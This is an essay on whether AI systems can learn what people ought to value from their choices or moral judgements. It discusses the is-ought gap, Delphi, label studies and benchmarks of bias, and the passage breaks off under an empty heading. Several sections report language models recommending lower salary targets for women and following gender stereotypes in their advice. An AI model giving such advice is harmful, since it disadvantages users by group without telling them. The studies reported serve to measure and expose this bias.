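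Under an exception to Russell's theorem, facts can entail a normative conclusion if they make it true whatever the ideals are. The exception covers Prior's first argument, because if tea is popular, the either-or sentence is true under any ideals. It also covers a more useful counterexample that Mavrodes published in 1964, based on the principle that people ought to do only what they can do. If the council has ten flats and cannot fit twenty families into them, it has no duty to do so. Similarly, complete information about people's preferences might show that no plan would satisfy them all. It would follow that a system had no duty to satisfy them all, but not whom it should disappoint.

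### Two gaps that look like one

We can't always tell what a person wants from her behaviour, and even if we could, we would still have to work out what she should want. These are separate problems, and only the first is a matter of inferring one fact from another. Suppose a man leaves a bookshop with a book he hasn't paid for. He may have meant to steal it, or he may have forgotten he was holding it. An onlooker might not know which, though the man himself probably does. If he told us truthfully that he wanted to steal it, we would still have to decide whether he should keep it.

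Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem, that behaviour is compatible with any reward function, as an instance of Hume's problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the person's reward function as the "ought". But a recruiter's desire to have only white colleagues is also a fact about him, and one can believe he has it without thinking that he ought to. Inferring what he wants from what he does requires a premise about how his wants lead to his actions. Psychologists might one day supply part of that premise, but no discovery in psychology could supply the one Hume was asking for.

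The comparison can be read more charitably. To call part of someone's behaviour a mistake is to say that she should have acted differently, given what she wants. If nothing in her brain determines which parts are mistakes, an observer has to bring in a standard of good reasoning, which is normative. On this reading, Armstrong and Mindermann are right that an "ought" is missing. But it is an "ought" about how to pursue one's aims, and the shoplifter fully satisfies it.

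The same ambiguity appears elsewhere. In a short talk on the theorem, Armstrong said that behaviour alone cannot reveal what is "good or bad" for an agent, which goes further than saying it cannot reveal what the agent wants. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes normative assumptions as assumptions about an agent's preferences, beliefs or biases. A designer could get all of these right and still know only what the agent wants, not what is good for it.

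The Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values* describes a research project led by Owain Evans at Oxford, subtitled *Learning "Ought", not "Is"*. The aim was for a program to infer people's preferences from their choices while allowing for impulse, procrastination and poor planning. For example, people plan routes less well than Google Maps does, so the road they took may not be the one that best suits their preferences. The "ought" in the subtitle refers to what people would do if they pursued their preferences well. Evans planned to compare the program's inferences with people's own judgements of their preferences. This is a sensible way to test whether the program has identified those preferences correctly, but it would not test whether people should have them.

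The opposite confusion also occurs. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, points out that a person who picks one option over another may be acting on a deep ethical commitment, a whim, a wish to conform, a misunderstanding, or a plan to influence the AI that is learning from her. Spizzirri attributes this ambiguity to the gap between what people choose and what they ought to choose. But all five explanations concern what was in her mind, so the ambiguity belongs to the first gap.

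### The charge of a naturalistic fallacy

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that many AI designers commit a naturalistic fallacy by inferring an "ought" from an "is". They think this mistake is easy to make because the word "values" has two meanings. It can mean what people find desirable, which researchers can observe, or ethical principles, which researchers cannot learn from observation alone. The fallacy is obvious in "Few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical", but harder to notice when a large dataset and an algorithm replace the premise.

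Most designers would probably say they do have a bridge premise, even if they seldom write it down. Kim and colleagues consider the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values we observe in people, and call it "unacceptable on its face" because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. In an earlier paper, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they also argue that the premise defeats itself, because people do not want to have all the values they observe in others.

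These objections are strongest against machines that imitate people. One robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Kim and colleagues remark that it might have learned to jostle people if its designers had trained it on a crowded New York street. But a machine that serves people's preferences need not behave as they do. A man who pads his expenses may want an honest accountant, and a machine that followed that preference wouldn't copy his cheating. The example of slavery is harder to answer, because slaveholders did want other people to help them keep slaves.

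Designers can leave bad behaviour out of the training data, but then they are using their own principles to decide what counts as bad. The Moral Machine, a website where millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, did not include race in its scenarios. Kim and colleagues object that the resulting values do not accurately describe what people think, and are not ethically sound either, since nobody examined the remaining preferences. The objection seems fair, although leaving race out was surely better than building racial preferences into cars.

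In their own proposal, Kim and colleagues use ethical principles and observation for different purposes. Suppose a man steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would tighten its security and he could no longer get away with it. His reasons therefore fail a test of whether everyone could act on them. The test comes from ethical theory, and observation helps to establish what shops would do. This division is clear, but the rule that people should act only on reasons that pass the test is also a bridge premise, and Kim and colleagues do not try to defend it in detail.

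### Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences

Hume's argument shows that designers need some premise linking what people prefer to what they should value, but it doesn't show that any particular premise is wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) gives three arguments against having a machine simply do what a person's behaviour reveals she prefers.

1. **People prefer things that harm them.** They may not know about the harm, they may be addicted, they may care far too little about the future, or they may want to hurt themselves.
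2. **People have preferences about how others live.** Some want to restrict other people's sexual or private lives, and some want to see others suffer or fail.
3. **Preferences adapt.** People who have had few opportunities may want less than they deserve.

Each of these objections depends on a standard other than preference: the first on what is good for a person, the second on other people's freedom and happiness, and the third on what people are entitled to. Somebody who thinks that only satisfying preferences matters could therefore reject all three, although that position is hard to hold when the preference is a wish to see others suffer.

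Giving people better information would help with part of the first problem. A smoker who learns the risks may no longer want to smoke. But Gabriel notes, following Hume, that a person can be fully informed, reason well about how to get what he wants, and still want to harm himself or others. Consulting an idealised version of each person has the same problem unless the person's aims are idealised too.

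Gabriel concludes that satisfying revealed preferences may be "a very weak proxy" for something like happiness or autonomy. This probably understates their value as evidence in some areas and overstates it in others. A commuter's choice of road is fairly good evidence of which road suits her, but a gambler's tenth visit to the casino in a month is poor evidence of what makes him happy.

### Does a utility function close the gap?

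Spizzirri argues that assuming each person has a utility function, and using data only to fill in the numbers, "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it", because treating people's values as a utility function is already a value judgement. Assistance games, for instance, make this assumption. The machine has to maximise a person's utility function without knowing it at the start, and learns about it by interacting with her.

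The charge applies only once a machine starts to maximise a utility function on people's behalf, because that involves a commitment to a view about values. Someone can use the function just to predict which roads people will take without making that commitment.

Spizzirri also thinks the assumption is false. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so some conflicts between them have no correct answer. Suppose a woman is choosing between staying near her sick father and taking a job abroad, and thinks neither is better. The employer then raises the salary by $100. She prefers the new offer to the old one, but still doesn't think it better or worse than staying. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give the two original options the same number, and any improvement to the job would then put it ahead.

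A system could instead keep several separate scores and leave some options unranked. Spizzirri replies that the system must still act, so it will have to weigh the scores against each other, choose arbitrarily and give up its claim to be aligned, or ask a person every time. It seems too harsh to say that a system gives up its claim to be aligned if it chooses arbitrarily. The woman has to act too, and she does not betray her values if she takes the job without thinking it the better option.

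Every argument for an "ought" needs a normative premise, so critics can accuse any such argument of moving the is-ought gap rather than closing it. The accusation is fair against people who present a utility function as neutral mathematics, but weaker against those who admit that maximising it is a value judgement and are willing to defend that judgement.

### Preferences as evidence

A more modest defence of value learning is that preferences are evidence of what is valuable, just as a witness's statement is evidence of what happened. Hume's argument does not rule this out, because it is about what facts entail, and evidence can support a conclusion without entailing it.

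Suppose that either a park or a car park would be better for a neighbourhood, and that we start with no idea which. Suppose too that each resident, independently of the others, has a 60% chance of preferring whichever is better. If seven residents out of ten prefer the park, the odds that the park is better are

(0.6 / 0.4)^(7 − 3) ≈ 5 to 1

But if a shared misconception gives each resident only a 40% chance of preferring the better option, the same seven votes imply odds of about 5 to 1 that the car park is better. We cannot tell from the preferences alone whether the figure is 60% or 40%, because it describes how preferences relate to value. The researchers who studied hospital software could check health spending against blood tests. To check preferences that way, we would need cases where we already knew what was valuable.

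People generally want food, health and friendship, and hardly anyone doubts that these are good for them. Kim and colleagues allow that preferences may be rough indicators of value, and this seems right where people have tried the options and can tell how things turned out. This defence of relying on preferences is weakest where a whole society shares a prejudice or has lowered its hopes in the same way, because the errors then point in one direction and adding more people only increases our confidence in the wrong answer.

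### If a person's good is getting what she wants

Some philosophers, Baber among them, equate a person's good with getting what she wants. If they are right, learning what someone wants is enough to learn what is good for her. The theory is itself a bridge premise, but serious arguments support it. One attraction is that it doesn't count a person's life as going well if it contains nothing she cares about, whatever anyone else thinks.

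The theory has trouble with wants that have little to do with the person's own life. A woman may want a distant forest to survive, but if it does and she never hears about it, it is hard to see how her life improves. The theory also has trouble with deprived people who have stopped wanting much.

Even if the theory is correct, it only establishes what is good for each person. On this view, the trinket may well make the shopper's life better. As Gabriel points out, stealing can be in someone's interest without that person being entitled to steal. To conclude what anyone ought to do, we would need to add something like the utilitarian principle that people should bring about as much good as possible.

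Kim and colleagues warn that the word "utility" can hide the step from what people prefer to what they should value. Classical utilitarians use it for something they consider valuable in itself, such as happiness, while the utility in a learned model only measures what people prefer. Maximising this learned utility achieves what classical utilitarians recommend only if getting what one prefers makes life good.

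### If moral facts are natural facts

Naturalists about ethics believe that some moral claims are true and that ordinary facts make them true, perhaps facts about pleasure, human flourishing or what an ideal observer would feel. Pigden shows that Hume's argument does not refute naturalism, though many people have thought it does. Water is H₂O, although nobody could have worked this out from the meanings of the words. Goodness might likewise be some natural property, even if no definition reveals which.

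Pigden (2025) makes a related point about Russell's proof in a review of her book *Barriers to Entailment*. The kind of barrier that stops us from deducing an "ought" from an "is" also stops us from deducing claims about the future from claims about the past. Nobody concludes from this that claims about the future can't be true, so the barrier gives no reason to think that moral claims can't be true.

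Hume therefore did not rule out that a complete record of what people want could include the facts that make some things good. But naturalists disagree about which facts those are, and the record would not settle whether goodness is the satisfaction of preferences or something else, such as flourishing. Chemists could find out what water is by experimenting on samples, but it is much less clear what experiment would show what goodness is.

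Hume defined a virtue as any quality of mind that gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, and thought we could find out by observation which qualities do so. If he was right, a machine could learn about virtue from data on human feelings. The data would have to come from suitable spectators responding to people's characters, not from a log of purchases. Pigden doubts both Hume's definition and the assumption that people share enough of a moral sense for the method to work.

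Other philosophers reject Hume's conclusion outright. Smith (2018), in *From Knowledge of Our Existence to Normative Knowledge*, argues that we can derive some claims about what we ought to do from truths about our own nature that we know a priori, or without relying on observation. If the argument succeeds, we can derive an "ought" from an "is", but the argument's premises are not ones a learner could find in records of behaviour.

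### Supplying the premise openly

A designer could also just state the bridge premise. A routing service might adopt the rule "Suggest the legal route that this driver would like best." A definite recommendation then follows from the rule and facts about the driver, without any fallacy. Few people would object to the rule, because the driver can ignore the suggestion and the law already limits what she may do to others.

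This is probably the best reply for most systems in use today, and it works better the narrower the premise is. The broad premise "Machines ought to promote whatever people prefer" also applies to the council and the refugee families, and many people who would accept the routing rule would reject the broad premise in that case. The designer could add exceptions for cruel, uninformed or adapted preferences, but each exception is a further value judgement that needs its own defence.

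Stating a premise openly also doesn't give a designer the authority to impose it. Gabriel argues that in practice developers can align AI only with somebody's beliefs about value, and that reasonable people hold many different ones. He sees the task as finding principles that people can accept as fair despite disagreeing about morality. In the divided town, such a principle would have to determine how much weight the majority's wishes carry, and whether the refugee families, who don't live there yet, get a say.

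## Learning from moral judgements instead of choices

A shoplifter can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong. A program that only watches him learns that he steals, so an obvious remedy is to ask him, and everyone else, what people ought to do. When asked, people can condemn their own habits and discuss options that nobody has had. A mother who stays at home because childcare is too expensive can say that the city should make it cheaper.

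Learning from moral judgements also requires a premise linking what people judge to be right with what is right, because a judgement is still a fact about the person who makes it. This premise seems more plausible than the one about preferences, since someone making a moral judgement is at least trying to work out what is right. But people's judgements depend on how researchers phrase the question, and some of their ideas about what is right may come from what they are used to.

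### Judging facts and judging violations

Suppose a school bans short skirts and wants software that spots violations in photographs. The developers could ask people whether each skirt is short and count every short skirt as a violation. Or they could show people the rule and ask whether each outfit breaks it. One would expect the same result either way, because the rule depends only on the skirt's length.

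In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that the results differ. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each prohibited three features. The meal policy, for instance, ruled out meals with a lot of sugar, a lot of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.

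For each set of rules, the researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people per item answered factual questions about the three features without seeing the rule. If a person reported any of the features, the researchers counted that person's answer as a violation. Another twenty people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then gave their reasons.

People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups gave significantly different answers on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, with clothes and dogs in between. Among meals where people disagreed on the factual labels, the two groups differed significantly on 63%.

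Part of the gap could come from the way the researchers combined the factual answers, because three questions give people three chances to answer a careless "yes". If people wrongly report each feature 5% of the time, about 14% of harmless items will count as violations (1 − 0.95³). This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when judging violations.

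Another possible reason for the difference is that people who see the rule know more about the situation. An outfit may show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party. The researchers therefore told a third group the purpose of the factual questions before asking them, for example to find out whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". This group's answers still differed from the direct judgements. For meals and dogs, knowing the purpose made no significant difference to the factual answers. For comments, it widened the gap, and the share of comments with significantly different answers rose from about 4% to 10%.

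Balagopalan and her co-authors suspect that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgement could harm someone. Suppose a woman is 60% sure that a skirt is short. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should call it short. But if wrongly accusing a student is twice as bad as missing a violation, she should find a violation only when she is more than two thirds sure. She could therefore sensibly call the skirt short and still find no violation. The explanation fits the meals less well, where the gap was largest and it is hard to see whom a wrong judgement would hurt.

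The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label. Classifiers trained on factual labels flagged more violations than people who directly judged whether the rule was broken. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data. For comments, switching to direct judgements improved accuracy by about 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

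These tests used the direct judgements as the answer key, which gave classifiers trained on such judgements an advantage. The results are good evidence that the two kinds of label differ and that a developer who needs one shouldn't substitute the other, but they don't show that the more lenient judgements are right. If the rule concerned helmets on a building site, giving the benefit of the doubt could get somebody killed. The experiment also took the rules as given, so a participant who thought the dress code was sexist could apply it or quietly bend it, but was never asked whether a school should have such a code.

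### The Delphi dispute

In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a language model that gives moral verdicts on everyday situations. It rated "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as OK, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements from crowdworkers. Many of the situations they judged came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. On examples it had not seen before, Delphi's judgements were correct by the crowdworkers' standard 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading general-purpose model of the time.

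Delphi's builders said it described moral opinion and did not prescribe what was right. A month later, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) replied in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a system that issues moral verdicts is normative whatever its makers intend, because to call an action wrong is to say that people ought not to do it. They also noticed that the builders had highlighted some of Delphi's answers as approximately correct, which was unnecessary if the aim was only to report opinions. One of these answers was that pregnant women shouldn't drink coffee, although medical opinion on moderate amounts is divided.

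Talat and colleagues also objected that an average of people's moral judgements can't be checked against a measurement. At a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, the average of the crowd's guesses came very close to the weight of an ox, which anyone could check with a scale. In parts of Europe the majority holds hostile views of Roma people, and a model that learned from an average of moral judgements there could adopt the hostility. The critics called the approach "populism without democracy", since the people who supplied the judgements could neither debate the result nor hold anyone to account for it.

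In a revised paper in July 2022, Delphi's builders compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which describes what people in different countries think is right without prescribing it. They said that anyone who wanted to treat Delphi's answers as binding would need further arguments, which they had not offered, and that they did not endorse using it for real decisions. They also took no side on what averaging people's judgements achieves. Someone who believes in objective moral truths could hope that many judgements together come closer to them, as averaging many guesses can bring an estimate closer to the number of marbles in a jar, while someone who doesn't could treat the judgements as raw material for a moral theory.

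The comparison with a survey would have been fair if Delphi's answers had read like survey results, such as "Seven in ten American crowdworkers called this rude." An answer like "It's rude" leaves out who was asked and how many of them agreed. The revised paper also describes uses of Delphi that make the builders' position hard to maintain. They used its scores to choose between possible story continuations, and they cite other researchers who used it to steer game-playing agents towards social norms. In both cases the scores served as a standard. Talat and colleagues seem to have been right about this, even though the builders intended Delphi to be descriptive.

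The revision also tested whether Delphi distinguished what is from what should be. The builders combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make about 8,000 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. When the builders changed "have" to "should have", it disagreed with only 0.19%. The drop was larger for groups defined by social class or wealth, from 6.07% to 1.21%. So the model distinguished the two kinds of claim to some extent, though its remaining errors still involved groups such as homeless people.

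To reduce these errors, the builders took about 78,000 questions that users had typed into the public demonstration, many of them about gender, race or religion, and paid crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers. The retrained version disagreed with 0.68% of the "have" sentences and 0.14% of the "should have" ones. But the builders chose which topics needed correcting and which declaration to test against. They defended this by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that moral theory has to adjust common opinion and principles of justice to each other. That is a reasonable view, but it means that the finished system was no longer just a record of opinion.

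It also matters whose opinions a model learns. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 language models with 100 Americans on 400 rules of thumb from one of the collections behind Delphi. Both estimated what share of the public would agree with each rule. Every model came closest to people under 40, people who had never married, and people without children. Eight of the 11 came closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000. The subgroups were small and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the details may not hold for current models. Agreement among the people was no better than chance, while the models agreed with each other somewhat more, so consulting several models could give a false impression of consensus.

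### From what is common to what is right

Like choices, moral judgements can reflect existing conditions, because people tend to approve of what they see around them. Jiang and colleagues cite work by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, according to which people are more likely to say others should avoid an action if they believe most people avoid it.

In 2016, the psychologists Christina Tworek and Andrei Cimpian proposed an explanation for why people move from what is typical to what ought to be. When people wonder why something is common, they tend to look for a reason in the thing itself. For example, they may think that people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, and overlook the history of the custom or the efforts of florists. If the beauty of roses explains the custom, the custom seems good. In five studies with children and adults, Tworek and Cimpian found evidence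 that this habit encourages people to treat what is typical as what ought to be.

A mistaken explanation could make an unfair arrangement look right. Suppose most managers in a town are men. Someone who attributes this to men's natural authority may conclude that men should manage, while someone who knows that local firms refused to promote women for decades has no reason to think so. A survey of moral opinion would record both answers but not show that one depends on a mistaken explanation.

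If people approve more of behaviour when it is common, the effects of restricted options could also be mistaken for moral views. Suppose the percentage of people who approve of mothers having jobs is always 30 plus half the percentage of mothers who have them. If half of mothers are employed, 55% of people approve. If cheap childcare raises employment to 70%, approval rises to 65%. A machine that learned its values from a survey taken before the rise would learn from the lower approval figure, which was partly the result of expensive childcare.

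People don't approve of everything that is common. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, point out that cheating is quite common but few people would call it permissible. Their program learns norms from English sentences and keeps two separate entries for each action, one for how often people do it and one for whether it is allowed. "People often cheat" changes only the frequency entry, and "You should not cheat" changes only the permissibility entry. This prevents the program from confusing the two, but it can't help if the person teaching it has already confused them.

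People also infer what someone should do from what will happen if he does it. *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought* gives the example that if olive oil will make Martin's recipe taste better, we readily infer that he should use it. The inference depends on the unstated premise that better-tasting food is worth having, which few people would dispute. But the consequences of an action often depend on how other people behave. If employers resent women who ask for high salaries, the same kind of inference leads to the conclusion that women should ask for less.

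### Who is likely to be chosen and who should be

Language models learn from text that contains both descriptions of the world and opinions about how it should be, so a model asked for a recommendation may give something closer to a forecast. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) test how well models keep the two apart, using a benchmark of 697 pairs of people with identical qualifications, such as two applicants for one interview. The people in each pair differ in race and often also in gender, class or age, and only one belongs to a group that has historically done well in that setting. The scenarios cover hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation.

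The researchers asked six models who was likely to be chosen and, separately, who should be. Another model then sorted the answers by whether they favoured one person or treated both equally, with declining to choose counted as equal treatment. A human checker agreed with this sorting in 98.8% of 720 cases.

The main score is the share of equal answers to "should" questions minus the share of equal answers to "likely" questions. A model scores 100 points if it always recommends equal treatment but always predicts that one person will do better, and 0 if it answers both kinds of question in the same way. The table shows averages over the six settings, and the last column shows the score without an instruction that required the model to select one candidate in 255 of the scenarios.

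| Model | Equal answers to "should" | Equal answers to "likely" | Score | Score without forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 24% | 55 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 18% | 52 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66% | 22% | 43 | 67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 26% | 42 | 57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 73% | 6 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 98% | −14 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 came last because it almost never predicted that anyone would be treated differently. Its recommendations about who should be chosen were the most equal of the six, so it would have ranked first on a test of those alone. The benchmark doesn't check whether predictions are accurate, and some of GPT-5.5's may be, even though they look like a refusal to acknowledge discrimination. The large hiring audits found gaps of only a few percentage points between matched applicants, so for some of these pairs "about equally likely" may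 be a better forecast than a confident prediction that the white man will get the interview.

The order of the candidates turned out to matter a great deal. In the main test, the historically favoured candidate always came first. When the researchers reversed the order, every model still tended to pick whoever came first in the hiring and housing questions that required a choice. They measured the direction of the unequal answers on a scale from +1, where all of them favour the historically favoured candidate, to −1, where all favour the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6's hiring recommendations scored +0.68 in the original order and −0.91 in the reversed one. The effects of group and position can be separated like this:

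- Effect of group: (0.68 − 0.91) / 2 ≈ −0.11
- Effect of position: (0.68 + 0.91) / 2 ≈ +0.80

The model slightly preferred disadvantaged applicants but very strongly preferred the first name on the list, so in the original order alone it appeared to prefer privileged applicants. After correction for this order effect, all six models leaned towards the disadvantaged applicant in hiring. The models' ranking on the main score was the same in both orders, but the score was sensitive to wording. In a simplified version of the questions, removing the word "likely" cut GPT-OSS 120B's score from 51 to 6.

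Bhargava and colleagues took equal treatment as their target because the candidates have the same qualifications, and because American discrimination law and hiring audits use the same standard. They acknowledge that others would favour the disadvantaged of two otherwise equal candidates, for instance to make up for past exclusion. They argue that their main score is still meaningful on that view because it measures whether a model distinguishes the two questions, not whom it favours.

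A model can distinguish the two questions perfectly and still score 0. If it always predicts that the privileged candidate will win and always recommends the other one, it never gives an equal answer to either question. Claude Opus 4.6 favoured one candidate in its prediction and the other in its recommendation in 64 of the 150 hiring scenarios, although the order of the candidates explains some of these cases. The score also gives no credit to a model that chooses between two identical applicants for one interview by tossing a fair coin and names the winner, even though the toss treats them equally.

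### Advice that repeats disparities

People usually ask chatbots for advice about themselves rather than about two matched candidates, and the answer may depend on who they seem to be. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested this with 86,000 questions about negotiating a job offer, changing the candidate's gender while keeping qualifications, occupations and employers the same.

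In the first 6,000 questions, where candidates stated their gender, the models advised men to ask for $2,408 more than women on average. In the other 80,000, only a first name and pronouns indicated gender, but all four models still recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The average gap was $5,820, or about $2,500 without Claude.

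Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had the highest score in the main test on the matched pairs. The two results are compatible because the main test presents both candidates side by side and spells out their race and gender, which is an obvious cue that the question is about fairness. That cue is missing when a prompt contains only one woman's name and a request for a salary figure. Good behaviour on the benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to the advice that people receive one at a time.

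The models also gave men and women different priorities, although none of the questions mentioned children or family. In the open-ended answers, 80% of the suggestions to negotiate for childcare support went to women, and 61% of the suggestions to ask for shares in the company went to men. When the models ranked a fixed list of 25 terms, they put remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women, and relocation assistance and severance pay higher for men. The researchers asked 500 Americans how strongly they associated each term with a caregiver or a breadwinner. The priorities the models gave followed these associations closely, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

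Born and colleagues argue that even if the models are just predicting what women and men tend to want, this is still statistical discrimination, because it applies a group average to someone who has said nothing about her own wishes. They add that circumstances shape the average. In one study they cite, the difference between men's and women's stated interest in family-friendly terms shrinks when people see clearly how much those terms will reduce their later pay. Differing preferences are also a much weaker defence for salaries than for parental leave, since some women do want more flexibility than most men but hardly anyone wants less money for the same job.

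A better defence is that the advice may be prudent. If employers penalise women who ask for a lot, a lower target could give a woman a better chance of getting the job. But an adviser who believed this could tell her so and let her decide whether to take the risk, instead of making the decision for her by giving a lower figure without an explanation.

People who follow such advice may also help make the forecast true. Suppose a woman asks for $2,408 less than an equally qualified man, both get what they ask for, and both receive raises of 3% a year. Over ten years she will earn about $27,600 less. Her lower salary then enters the data that others may use to estimate what women earn or expect. Born and colleagues did not test whether people follow the advice, so the size of this effect is unknown. They also could not tell whether the gap came from the text the models learned from or from later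 training. Their study covers only American jobs and names common among white Americans.

Earlier models had similar problems. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked four models what starting salary a job applicant in Denver should request, and varied the applicant's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 showed a significant difference, whereas a 5% threshold would produce about 20 by chance. Women often got lower figures than men, and refugees lower figures than people who described themselves as expatriates. When the researchers told models to take on these identities and sit a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the bias in the salary advice.

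Telling a model to be fair doesn't reliably help. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), researchers told models to act as a senior human resources expert with fairness training instead of as a regular recruiter. The gap between the salaries for men and women changed significantly in nine of 15 comparisons, by $250 to $1,004, narrowing in some and widening in others.

This kind of bias is also hard to notice for the people it affects. Born and colleagues point out that an employer can compare the terms it offers to men and women. A woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request can't see what it would have told a man, and the figure she gets may look reasonable.

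## Methods of correction and the values they assume

Lena works in a warehouse and has three times turned down a place on an evening course for supervisors. The course would cost her $600 in lost overtime, and without that money she would fall behind on a loan and owe another $800 in charges. Passing would lead to a one-year post that pays $2,000 more than her current job. Lena puts her chance of passing at 10% because nobody she knows has passed such a course. Among workers with similar records who take it, 60% pass.

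If we count only money, the course is worth her chance of passing times $2,000, minus its cost to her. The answer depends on whose estimate of her chances we use and on whether her lender would let her postpone the payments.

| Chance of passing | Loan payments stay as they are | Lender postpones the payments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Lena's estimate) | 200 − 1,400 = −$1,200 | 200 − 600 = −$400 |
| 60% (actual pass rate) | 1,200 − 1,400 = −$200 | 1,200 − 600 = +$600 |

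Lena believes the −$1,200 figure describes her position, so she declines the training. Changing only her expectations or only her debt would not change her answer. A program that learned from past acceptances would infer that she dislikes training, and her employer might stop offering it to her. Researchers have proposed several ways to correct such mistakes, but they disagree about which of the four figures should guide the employer, and some would use none of them.

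### Discarding suspect choices

Behavioural welfare economics tries to work out what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a well-known 1990 experiment in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked students to value a coffee mug. Some students chose between the mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said at which prices they would sell it. Everyone could leave with either a mug or money, yet the median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers.

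Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious way to handle such conflicts. One option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If we treat the two medians as the answers of one person, the rule works like this:

- **Mug or $2.** She picks the mug whether she is choosing or selling, so the mug is better.
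- **Mug or $5.** She takes the money when choosing and keeps the mug when selling, so the rule gives no verdict.
- **Mug or $10.** She takes the money both times, so the money is better.

The mug is therefore worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to her. Bernheim and Rangel proved that under weak assumptions such rankings never form a cycle, and that no other rule can draw more distinctions without overruling some of the person's choices.

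An analyst who wants a single figure has to leave some choices out. Discarding the sales gives $3.12, and discarding the other choices gives $7.12. Bernheim and Rangel allow for this, but they point out that we can't work out which choices to discard from the choices alone. Suppose someone picks one option when she decides in advance and the other when she decides at the time. We could trust the early choice because she made it calmly, or the late one because only then could she appreciate the options.

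Even an analyst who discards nothing has to decide which differences between two situations matter. Bernheim and Rangel use the term "ancillary condition" for a feature that may affect a choice but that a planner should ignore, such as which option is the default. They suggest treating a feature as part of the outcome if it would stay the same when someone else made the decision. A car's colour passes this test, and so do Lena's $800 in charges, because she would owe them whoever enrolled her. Her pessimism affects only her own choosing, so it is ancillary.

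An analyst could therefore discard Lena's three refusals because a false belief produced them. But that would leave no choices to analyse, and Bernheim and Rangel's method needs at least one retained choice for every finite set of options. The employer would have to show her the real pass rate and ask again. She would still say no, since the course would cost her $200 more than it brought in. The method would treat that refusal as correct, because it does not count her debt as a reason to discard a choice.

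Infante and colleagues object to a more ambitious approach, which they call preference purification. Its defenders treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. According to Infante and colleagues, this assumes that each of us has a perfectly rational agent inside, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts what it wants. Nobody has described the psychology of this inner agent, and economists take its rationality for granted.

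Infante and colleagues discuss a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier. Hunger explains why the choices differ, but we can't infer from it whether an apple or a Mars bar was the right one. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, such as when a household pays more than it needs to for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. In that case, we can rank the options by price without relying on anyone's state of mind.

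They mainly target Hausman and the advocates of "nudges", Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler. The objection mostly doesn't apply to Bernheim and Rangel, who define welfare by choices and don't claim to uncover anything behind them. But their approach becomes open to the objection if an analyst discards the selling price as a mistake, because calling a choice a mistake requires some standard to judge it against.

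*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without the inner agent. It relies on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how she reasons). An observer can check whether attitudes fit together without assuming that anyone has a flawless reasoner inside them. This seems a fair answer to the objection that purification rests on bad psychology, but it doesn't help much with the mug, because any figure from $3.12 to $7.12 would be coherent.

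### Inferring the state of mind behind a choice

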